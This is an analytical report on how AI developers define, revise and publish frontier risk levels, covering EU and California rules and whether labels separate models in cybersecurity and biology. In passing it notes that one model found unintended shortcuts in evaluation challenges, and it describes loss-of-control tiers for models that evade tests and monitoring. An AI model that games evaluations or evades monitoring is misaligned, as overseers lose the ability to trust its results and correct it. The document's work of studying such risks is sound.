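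The company did have evidence for the lower result. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time and left out details an attacker would need. Outside testers found some benefit for people with technical training but little for others, and the model sometimes made them worse off. Google DeepMind also considered early results from a laboratory trial with novices, though that trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Better answers to multiple-choice questions do not refute any of this. But the company did not publish a result for Gemini 3 Pro under the old definition, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from the new definition and how much from better evidence. The company kept its safeguards in place despite the lower result.

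The cybersecurity alert threshold no longer distinguishes between the leading models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it first, followed by Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro has also reached it, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. But the models' scores differ a good deal. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in one set, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but the company's experts thought it could probably have solved those without one.

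A test can show little further progress once a model solves 11 of its 12 challenges. Google DeepMind had expected this and commissioned 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, so the company concluded that the model was still below the CCL. This result is strong evidence that the model could not carry out such attacks alone, but weaker evidence about the CCL, which concerns how much a model helps human attackers. Someone who can complete the stages that the model cannot may still benefit greatly from its help with the other stages.

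The new challenges also show that a developer can restore a warning without raising the threshold on the old test. Scores on the harder set start from zero, so the next model's progress will be visible. But this only works as a warning if the company decides in advance how many of the 13 challenges a model may solve before it counts as close to the CCL.

The evidence for the finding on AI research is less direct. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on five research tasks that take a person several hours, and the model's combined score was well below the alert threshold. The company concluded from this that the model could neither automate research nor substantially accelerate it. The score supports the first conclusion better than the second, because a model can speed up a team by doing part of its work. Version 3.0 lets the company use its own rate of progress as evidence, which would address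 acceleration more directly.

The manipulation study had 610 participants. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot told to persuade them, and the others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in opinion and whether participants would sign a petition or donate money. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both outperformed the flashcards on most measures, but did not differ significantly from each other. Neither model came near the alert threshold.

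Gemini 3.7 Flash was among the first models that Google DeepMind assessed against the TCLs, and it reached none. The company did not repeat the full assessment for Gemini 3.8 Flash because it found no meaningful new capabilities. Its earlier *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* similarly relies on the results for the more capable Gemini 3 Pro, and its model card *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* refers to the evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. This saves work and is reasonable if the later model is no more capable. It also means that several releases share a result that the company carried over instead of testing each model separately.

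No model is known to have reached either TCL, so the new levels have not yet separated any Gemini models from one another. They have not obviously changed the safeguards either. The model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* says that Google DeepMind had recently strengthened its frontier safety mitigations, although the model had reached no level that required this. Flash models are usually less capable than the largest Gemini models, so they are not a demanding test of the lower thresholds. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced in September 2026, would be a better test, but it is unclear whether the company has published a safety report on it. In July, Google DeepMind listed only one full report on its safety page, for Gemini 3 Pro.

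## Legal requirements on risk levels and their revision

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can still revise their risk levels without a regulator's approval. But the EU's Code of Practice now sets conditions for the levels of developers that sign it, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and justify significant changes. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework to meet both sets of rules, in which its High and Critical levels largely reappear as Tier 2 and Tier 3.

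### What the EU Code requires of risk tiers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to such models. Independent experts drafted a code that developers can follow to show they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on risk levels.

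That chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls risk levels "systemic risk tiers". A signatory has to define tiers for each systemic risk it identifies, and the tiers must:

- describe what a model can do, although they may also take account of its tendencies or of risk estimates;
- be measurable;
- include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

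A signatory must use tiers to decide whether risks from CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation are acceptable. For other risks, such as those to privacy or public mental health, it may use other criteria only if tiers do not suit the risk.

The chapter's glossary does not define "measurable". The chapter lets signatories express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical", so the term probably does not require a number. If it means that two evaluators should reach the same result, many existing thresholds would probably not qualify, including OpenAI's, which refers to "many" critical systems. The chapter's drafters asked the EU's AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *AI Act Documents*, and that guidance could settle what the term means.

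A signatory must also outline the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must come with an explanation of its assumptions. Published estimates would give outsiders some of the early warning they lost when OpenAI removed its Low and Medium levels. But signatories only have to publish a summary of their framework, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. OpenAI's public document contains no such estimates.

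### When a model reaches the top level

The requirement for an unreached tier most affects frameworks with few tiers for a risk. If a developer's only tiers for cyberattacks are High and Critical, they meet the requirement as long as its best model is High. Once a model reaches Critical, they no longer meet it for that model. The developer then has to change its tiers, because cyber offence is one of the four listed risks and it can't switch to another kind of criterion for those. OpenAI created this situation when it designated Astra as Critical in September 2026.

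The table shows which changes would satisfy the requirement.

| Change to the ladder | Does it leave an unreached tier? |
|---|---|
| Add a level above Critical | Yes, if the model does not already meet its threshold |
| Split Critical in two | Yes, if the model falls in the lower part |
| Make Critical harder to reach | Yes, if the model drops back to High |
| Count a model's tendencies as well as its abilities | Yes, if the model lacks the dangerous tendencies |
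| Add a level between High and Critical | No |
| Bring back Low and Medium | No |

The Code therefore pushes developers to add risk levels above those their models have reached, but it does not require them to distinguish between models at lower levels. A signatory could comply with just two levels, with all its models in the lower one. A single threshold is enough if no model has reached it, as with Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation.

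Making the Critical level harder to reach would be the least visible change, because the level would keep its name. Considering a model's tendencies when assigning its risk level would let a developer distinguish an obedient model from a disobedient one with the same abilities. This approach suits loss-of-control risks better than misuse risks, because someone who steals a model can retrain it to behave differently.

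The Code puts some limits on rewording risk tiers for convenience. A signatory must justify how its tiers keep risk acceptable, and it may proceed with a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that although developers choose how much risk to accept, having to define their tiers in advance prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This is too optimistic, because a signatory has to confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but the chapter does not clearly apply this deadline to later updates.

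Signatories must also include a safety margin for weak testing, safeguards that fail and improvements to the model after the assessment. This gives them a reason to treat a model as having reached a tier when they are unsure. The Code does not specify whether a tier assigned as a precaution counts as reached. If it does, a cautious developer will run out of unreached tiers sooner than a less cautious one with an equally capable model.

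### Publishing and justifying a revision

California lets large developers decide how to structure their risk levels. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which is part of SB 53, requires them to publish a framework describing how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so one threshold is enough. If a developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

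The EU Code and SB 53 differ in which changes they cover and who gets to see the explanation.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | Every update | Material modifications |
| Explanation | A change log describing how and why the framework changed | A justification for the modification |
| Who receives it | The AI Office, without redactions; the public may get only a summary | The public, with redactions for trade secrets, security or legal reasons |
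| Deadline | Five business days after the developer confirms the update | 30 days |
| Regular review | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework | At least once a year |

Both deadlines fall after the change, so a developer can start using a revised framework before explaining the revision. Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The amendment predates both sets of rules but shows how the deadlines would work. Under the EU deadline, the AI Office would have received the new text by 21 May, one day before the release. Under California's deadline, Anthropic could have waited until 13 June, three weeks after the release.

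Anthropic might not have owed Californians a justification. It called the amendment "a minor revision", and the law's section on frameworks does not define "material". The developer is the first to decide whether a change is material, and it has an interest in describing a new threshold as a clarification. The EU Code covers minor updates too, but outsiders may never see the full change log. A small rewording that moves a model to a different risk level could therefore go without a public explanation under both sets of rules.

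SB 53 also sets no standard for the justification. OpenAI's explanation in 2025 that Low and Medium were "not operationally involved" in its work would probably have met the requirement. But the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A developer that gave a false reason for removing a level would risk breaking the law.

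Illinois and New York have followed California. The Illinois law requires developers to publish and justify material changes within 30 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the same duty in the proposed amendment to New York's RAISE Act. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write detailed rules under it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

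SB 53 also requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety framework. A California developer that ignores its published framework now breaks the law, whereas Coggins and colleagues had dismissed OpenAI's 2025 framework as "nothing more than a PDF file". A developer can still change its framework, and it then no longer has to keep the commitments it removed.

### OpenAI's three tiers

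OpenAI wrote a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, instead of revising its Preparedness Framework. The new document, published on 28 May 2026, is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It has three tiers for three of the Code's four listed risks.

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help no better than public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack | Nearly the same wording as High | The same criteria as Critical |
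| CBRN | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help for experts | The same criterion as High, including the 2021 baseline | The same criteria as Critical |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Works at about expert level; reliably evades many kinds of test and monitoring | Outperforms the best experts; monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control |
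| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None |

Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, except that Tier 2 for cyber offence also requires the model to give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". This condition could exclude a model that mainly helps large, well-equipped attackers.

The 2025 framework had no name for the level below High, which is now called Tier 1. Tier 1 does not restore the distinction between Low and Medium. For CBRN, for example, it ranges from information anyone could find with a search engine to step-by-step guidance with specific parameters.

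The tiers for loss of control have no close equivalent in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI uses them to grade much of what it had moved into research categories without levels in 2025. It describes these tiers as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, so the Code may have led it to write thresholds before it had much confidence in them.

The tiers are also hard to apply because each one combines how well a model works with how well it hides what it is doing. A model could program at an expert level and still be easy to monitor, and OpenAI does not explain whether such a model belongs in Tier 1 or Tier 2.

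The clearest gap is harmful manipulation, for which the Code requires tiers but OpenAI sets none. The Code does not allow a signatory to replace tiers with monitoring for a listed risk. OpenAI argues that it can deal with influence operations better by monitoring how people use a model than by testing the model before release. That may be right, and it is consistent with the company's reasons for dropping persuasion in 2025. The fuller version that OpenAI must give the AI Office could contain tiers for manipulation, although the company writes that it is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess the risk.

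OpenAI has tiers for CBRN threats, but Tier 2 covers only biological and chemical threats, and no tier deals specifically with nuclear or radiological weapons. The reasons are much the same as those OpenAI gave in 2025.

### Two frameworks with different obligations

OpenAI defines severe harm much more broadly in the legal document than in the Preparedness Framework. The legal document's definition is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, while the framework's is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet the legal document's upper tiers are almost the same as the framework's High and Critical levels. A model that gave an expert a little help with a chemical attack could contribute to more than 50 deaths and still be in Tier 1. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels are meant for roughly this intermediate kind of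 harm.

The two documents also differ at their top risk levels, because the Preparedness Framework requires a halt to development at Critical and the *Frontier Governance Framework* has no similar rule for Tier 3. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it decides case by case which safeguards make the risk acceptable. Since OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, its legal duty to follow its framework probably does not cover the halt in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could still break the law by making misleading statements about that halt.

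The public document also does not set out separate safeguards for each tier, although a Tier 3 model is more dangerous than a Tier 2 model. It lists measures such as monitoring and encryption of model weights, which OpenAI tailors to a model's abilities.

OpenAI acknowledges in the document that some of its tests can help rule out a tier but cannot prove that a model has reached one. It also confirms that it has assigned levels as a precaution, so the tiers have the same ambiguity as the High label.

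OpenAI's cyber tiers of May 2026 end at Tier 3. Astra met the wording that Tier 3 shares with the Critical level, so OpenAI needs to add another cyber tier or change Tier 3 to satisfy the Code for that model. If OpenAI makes a material update, its own rules require it to inform two boards or board committees and publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

### What developers can still decide

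Neither the Code nor SB 53 sets the number of levels, their names or the thresholds between them. Developers can also choose the baseline for measuring uplift. They can remove a lower level, as OpenAI did, if they explain the change where the rules require it.

Removing a whole risk area is harder for a signatory when it is one of the four on the EU list. Anthropic deleted its references to cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, so it has to define cyber tiers in another document to satisfy the Code. OpenAI similarly keeps its legal tiers separate.

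The rules on revisions also do not require a developer to publish what level its existing models would have under the new wording, which would be the most useful information for anyone comparing labels from before and after a change. EU signatories need some of this information for their own forecasts, since they have to know the highest tier that any of their models has reached, but they don't have to publish it for each model.

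It is unclear whether any regulator has questioned a revision of risk levels. The AI Office has to treat the information it receives under the Code as confidential, so it could challenge a threshold without outsiders hearing of it.

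## Whether the revised levels tell models apart better

Older models have not been relabelled under the revised levels, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough labels for a rough comparison. OpenAI's 2025 revision removed a real distinction between models in biology. In cybersecurity, the two remaining levels later separated its models well, but only by generation.

### OpenAI's labels in bits

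A simple rule is to count every release with a reported level in the risk area, treating models released together with the same label as one. In biology before April 2025, GPT-4o was Low, while o1 and GPT-4.5 were Medium. METR adds an earlier pair, o1-preview and o1-mini, also rated Medium. The latest release is GPT-6.2, which came out on 17 November 2026 as Astra and the lighter Sol. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI rated both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. In the table, H is the entropy, the average number of bits a reader learns from a label.

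| Releases | Biology | H | Cybersecurity | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2025, four levels | 1 Low, 3 Medium | 0.81 | 2 Low | 0 |
| The same releases, two levels | 4 below High | 0 | 2 below High | 0 |
| April 2025 to November 2026, two levels | 1 below High, 4 High | 0.72 | 4 below High, 3 High, 3 Critical | 1.57 |

Merging Low and Medium removed all 0.81 bits of information that the biology ratings had given readers. It removed none in cybersecurity, but that count covers only two releases, and a third release rated Medium would have raised the entropy (H) from 0 to 0.92 bits. The figures cover too few releases to establish a pattern, though they can illustrate one.

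The later cybersecurity labels carry almost 1.58 bits, the maximum for three levels. By this measure they worked better than the biology labels ever did. But a model's level can be told from its release date alone. Models released in the same period all have the same level (H is zero), so the label did not help a customer choose between OpenAI's newest models.

Keeping Low and Medium could have helped separate later models only where more than one release was below High. In biology, only the o3 and o4-mini release was, so keeping both levels would have added no information. In cybersecurity, four releases were below High, and splitting them evenly between Low and Medium would have added 0.4 bits of information, but no release since February 2026 was below High.

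For self-improvement, by contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet the High threshold, and GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it. This implies that ten releases since April 2025 are below High and one is at High, so knowing a release's level provides 0.44 bits of information. Splitting the ten lower releases evenly between two levels would add 0.91 bits. The thresholds OpenAI removed in 2025 would therefore be most useful for self-improvement, where its models have taken longest to reach High.

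### Anthropic's weapons thresholds in bits

The same rule gives these counts for Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, which were CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 until February 2026 and are now CB-1 and CB-2.

| Thresholds | Below the lower one | Between the two | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.97 |
| CB-1 and CB-2 | None | Claude Mythos Preview; Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 0 |

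The fall in H from 0.97 to 0 does not show that the revision made the thresholds worse, because CB-1 is almost the same as CBRN-3 and the later row contains only Anthropic's strongest models. Adding one small model below CB-1 to that row would raise H to 0.92.

The May rewording of CB-2 may have mattered more. Mythos 5 came close to crossing the February threshold. If it had crossed it and Mythos Preview had not, the labels would have told the two models apart.

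### Which boundaries change safeguards

Many boundaries between levels make little difference to what a developer does. Microsoft and Meta, both in the table, kept a named level below High.

| Boundary | Do the safeguards change? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Low to Medium (until 2025) | No |
| OpenAI, below High to High | Yes, before release |
| OpenAI, High to Critical in cybersecurity | Yes, during development too, though OpenAI has since extended some of the monitoring to other models |
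| Anthropic, CB-1 | Yes, protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, CB-1 to CB-2 | Little, because Anthropic already protects against both dangers |
| Google DeepMind, weapons TCL | Yes on paper, but no model is known to have reached it |
| Microsoft, Low to Medium | No |
| Microsoft, Medium to High | Yes, further review, mitigations and stronger security |
| Microsoft, High to Critical | Only the security |
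| Meta, Moderate to High | Yes, before release |
| Meta, High to Critical | Yes, during development too |

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) still has four risk levels but only two release rules, one for Low and Medium and one for High and Critical. For High, Microsoft requires security against most cybercrime groups and insiders. For Critical, it promises its strongest security but lists only what the requirements "will likely include".

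Keeping both Low and Medium therefore gives Microsoft's staff no reason to tell them apart. The main tests are also meant to detect High and Critical capabilities, and Microsoft runs these tests only on models that do well enough on general benchmarks. The two lower levels could still inform outsiders, since Microsoft promises to publish each model's classification. That would provide the kind of information OpenAI's readers lost, if Microsoft chose carefully between Low and Medium even though nothing inside the company depended on the choice.

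Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has three levels: Critical, High, and "Moderate or lower". The lowest puts all models below High in one group, much as OpenAI's unnamed level does. Meta may release a model rated High only if safeguards reduce its risk to "Moderate or lower".

Meta's top level, Critical, depends partly on how the company plans to release the model. One way a model can reach it is if the model could uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". The same model could be High if Meta kept it behind its own filters and Critical if anyone could download its weights. Meta can reflect such differences in the level itself, whereas OpenAI handles them through access programmes.

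Meta also publishes its labels. For three versions of Muse Spark, its current model family, it has given risk levels before and after safeguards.

| Model | Chemical and biological, before safeguards | Cybersecurity, before safeguards | All areas, after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
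| Muse Spark 1.1 | High | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower |

The first two rows follow from Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, in which Meta ruled out High in every area except chemical and biological risk. The last row comes from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). If "not ruled out" counts as High, the cybersecurity labels before safeguards carry 0.92 bits of information and the biology labels carry none.

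The labels after safeguards can never distinguish two released models, because Meta's rule requires every released model to be "Moderate or lower". They show that Meta thinks it has followed its own policy. A reader who wants to compare models needs the labels from before safeguards.

### Labels against outside tests in cybersecurity

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the models have to break into. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate systems for office work, administration and research. Unlike earlier ranges, it contains no planted route for an attacker. A model has to recover the data that would give it administrative control of the research systems.

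AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three models with cyber safeguards switched off. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the median times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | OpenAI's level | Completed runs solved | Time per solution | Cost per solution |
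|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models fall in the same order by label as by result, and the gap in results between High and Critical is very wide. This is the best evidence from outside OpenAI that one of its boundaries separates models that really differ.

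The range result is weaker evidence that Astra should be rated Critical. The range had automated protection but no human defenders, AISI had switched off some Windows security features, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start. These flaws make the range easier to attack than a well-defended company. They matter less for ranking Astra above Sol, since Sol presumably had the same advantages and still failed.

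The two Astra models have the same label, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of its predecessor's time and cost. Both models solved every completed run on the new range, so it is already too easy for success rates to show this difference.

OpenAI's own test with recent flaws in the Chrome browser also shows a gap among three models rated Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in 53.5 per cent of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5 per cent. Sol, the cheaper everyday model, therefore beat GPT-6 Astra, September's flagship. This test is less independent than AISI's, because OpenAI may have used it when assigning the Critical label.

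Models at High also varied widely in capability. The Last Ones, an older AISI cyber range, is a 32-step attack on a small company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it in AISI's tests of April 2026, which included GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's first High model in cybersecurity. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released between two High models, finished 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's models stayed at High despite this improvement.

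Comparing models from different companies is even harder. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, performed about equally on a set of 70 short tasks. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold, and METR's comparison of twelve companies' frameworks did not include one from GLM-5.2's developer.

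Customers can't treat Meta's High and OpenAI's High as equivalent, even though the labels share a name. Meta could not rule out High for Muse Spark 1.1, yet in Meta's own tests the model succeeded at only 0.8 per cent of the tasks in ExploitGym, where models try to exploit flaws they are given. GPT-5.5 scored 14.8 per cent. On CyScenarioBench, another demanding test, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 0.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 26 per cent. Meta may apply High more cautiously than OpenAI does, or its High may concern different attacks, since its framework also covers large-scale fraud.

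A model can also change while its name stays the same. An early version of Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial equipment. A later version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. A label based on the early version would have been out of date without any new release.

In biology, giving GPT-6.2 Astra the same High label as earlier models may be accurate. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested the model before release, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models but no distinct step up in capability. SecureBio also found that, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in getting past the checks meant to catch dangerous biological orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. A level based only on capability would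 have been the same for both versions, despite this difference in safeguards.

### Four places inflation can go

A revision that reduces the number of models sharing one risk level may leave many models sharing another. In cybersecurity, this has happened at Critical, the level above High. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes tests for both High and Critical in biology, but only for Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI apparently no longer needs to check whether a flagship model is High in cybersecurity.

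OpenAI could add another level without waiting for a much stronger model. In the tests reported by Infobae, no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. No current model would reach a level based on such targets, and the EU Code requires at least one tier that no model has reached. Models would probably reach the new level eventually too, so adding it would only delay the problem.

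Precautionary designations can also put models that may have crossed a threshold in the same level as models that have. OpenAI labelled ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 High in biology without determining whether they had crossed the threshold. It then determined that the GPT-6.2 models "meet" it. Mowshowitz notes that their results on the High-level biology tests were slightly worse than before, and SecureBio saw no step change. OpenAI may have gathered firmer evidence from GPT-6 Astra in between, but readers cannot tell from the label alone when OpenAI concluded that a model had crossed the threshold.

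Meta merges the two cases in its July report by defining "reaching" the High threshold to mean that Meta could not rule out that a model had reached it. Meta writes in one passage that Muse Spark 1.1 demonstrated High capabilities in cybersecurity, and in another that Meta could not exclude them. Those claims would normally require different evidence.

A reworded threshold can also apply to more models. Version 1.1 of Meta's framework based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. In version 2, High requires only that the model could "substantially contribute" to one, which is possible even if other tools would also help. Meta had also promised to "stop development" of a Critical model if it could not mitigate the risks. Under version 2, development may proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

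Meta announced the new version and its first Muse Spark safety report on the same day, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The model could have been labeled High under the old wording too, but Meta did not publish a label under both versions, so readers have no common baseline for comparing Muse Spark with Meta's earlier models.

Developers can also leave many models at the same level and draw the useful distinctions through safeguards and access. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weapons findings, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* explains that Fable 5 is generally available with built-in safety classifiers. Mythos 5 lacks them, and Anthropic offers it only by invitation. Those differences matter more than the CB-1 finding to someone deciding whether a model is safe to give to staff.

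GPT-6.2 Astra is a similar case. Infobae reports that it is better at attacks than GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI tightened its default limits so much that ordinary customers get less help from it with permitted security work. Both models are labelled Critical. Such limits can protect people well, but they are harder to compare because each company designs its own programme and can change it without revising a threshold.

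### Did the labels rise because the models improved?

The simplest explanation for the higher labels is that the models became more dangerous, and in cybersecurity the evidence for this is strong. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. AISI had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

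At that pace, models pass through fixed levels quickly. OpenAI's new models were High in cybersecurity for about seven months before Astra reached Critical. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task a model can handle grows about 2.8-fold in seven months. Models would pass through Microsoft's autonomy levels just as fast. Low stops at software tasks that take a person one hour, and Medium covers tasks of a few hours. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, so models would go from one-hour tasks to four-hour tasks in a little over eight months.

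This explanation is compatible with designation inflation, but the remedy depends on what caused the rise. If greater capabilities caused it, a developer needs new levels above the old ones, with matching safeguards. If caution or new wording caused it, the developer needs better tests or a separate label for unproven cases.

A developer could help separate these causes by rerunning old models on current tests and labeling every model under one fixed wording of the thresholds. If the older models still came out lower, the rise would reflect capability. If they moved up to the same level as the new ones, either the old labels were too low or the threshold had become easier to meet. This would be simplest under the policies of xAI and Magic, which METR singles out for their emphasis on numerical benchmarks. With thresholds written in prose, people would have to judge the old models again, preferably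 without knowing their original labels.

Another check is to compare OpenAI's cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the same outside tests. OpenAI labeled Luna High in cybersecurity, the same as Sol, but had rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High eight months earlier. If Luna scored lower than the older model, greater capability could not explain its higher label. If it scored clearly higher, even the cheapest model had improved enough that it could plausibly share Sol's label.
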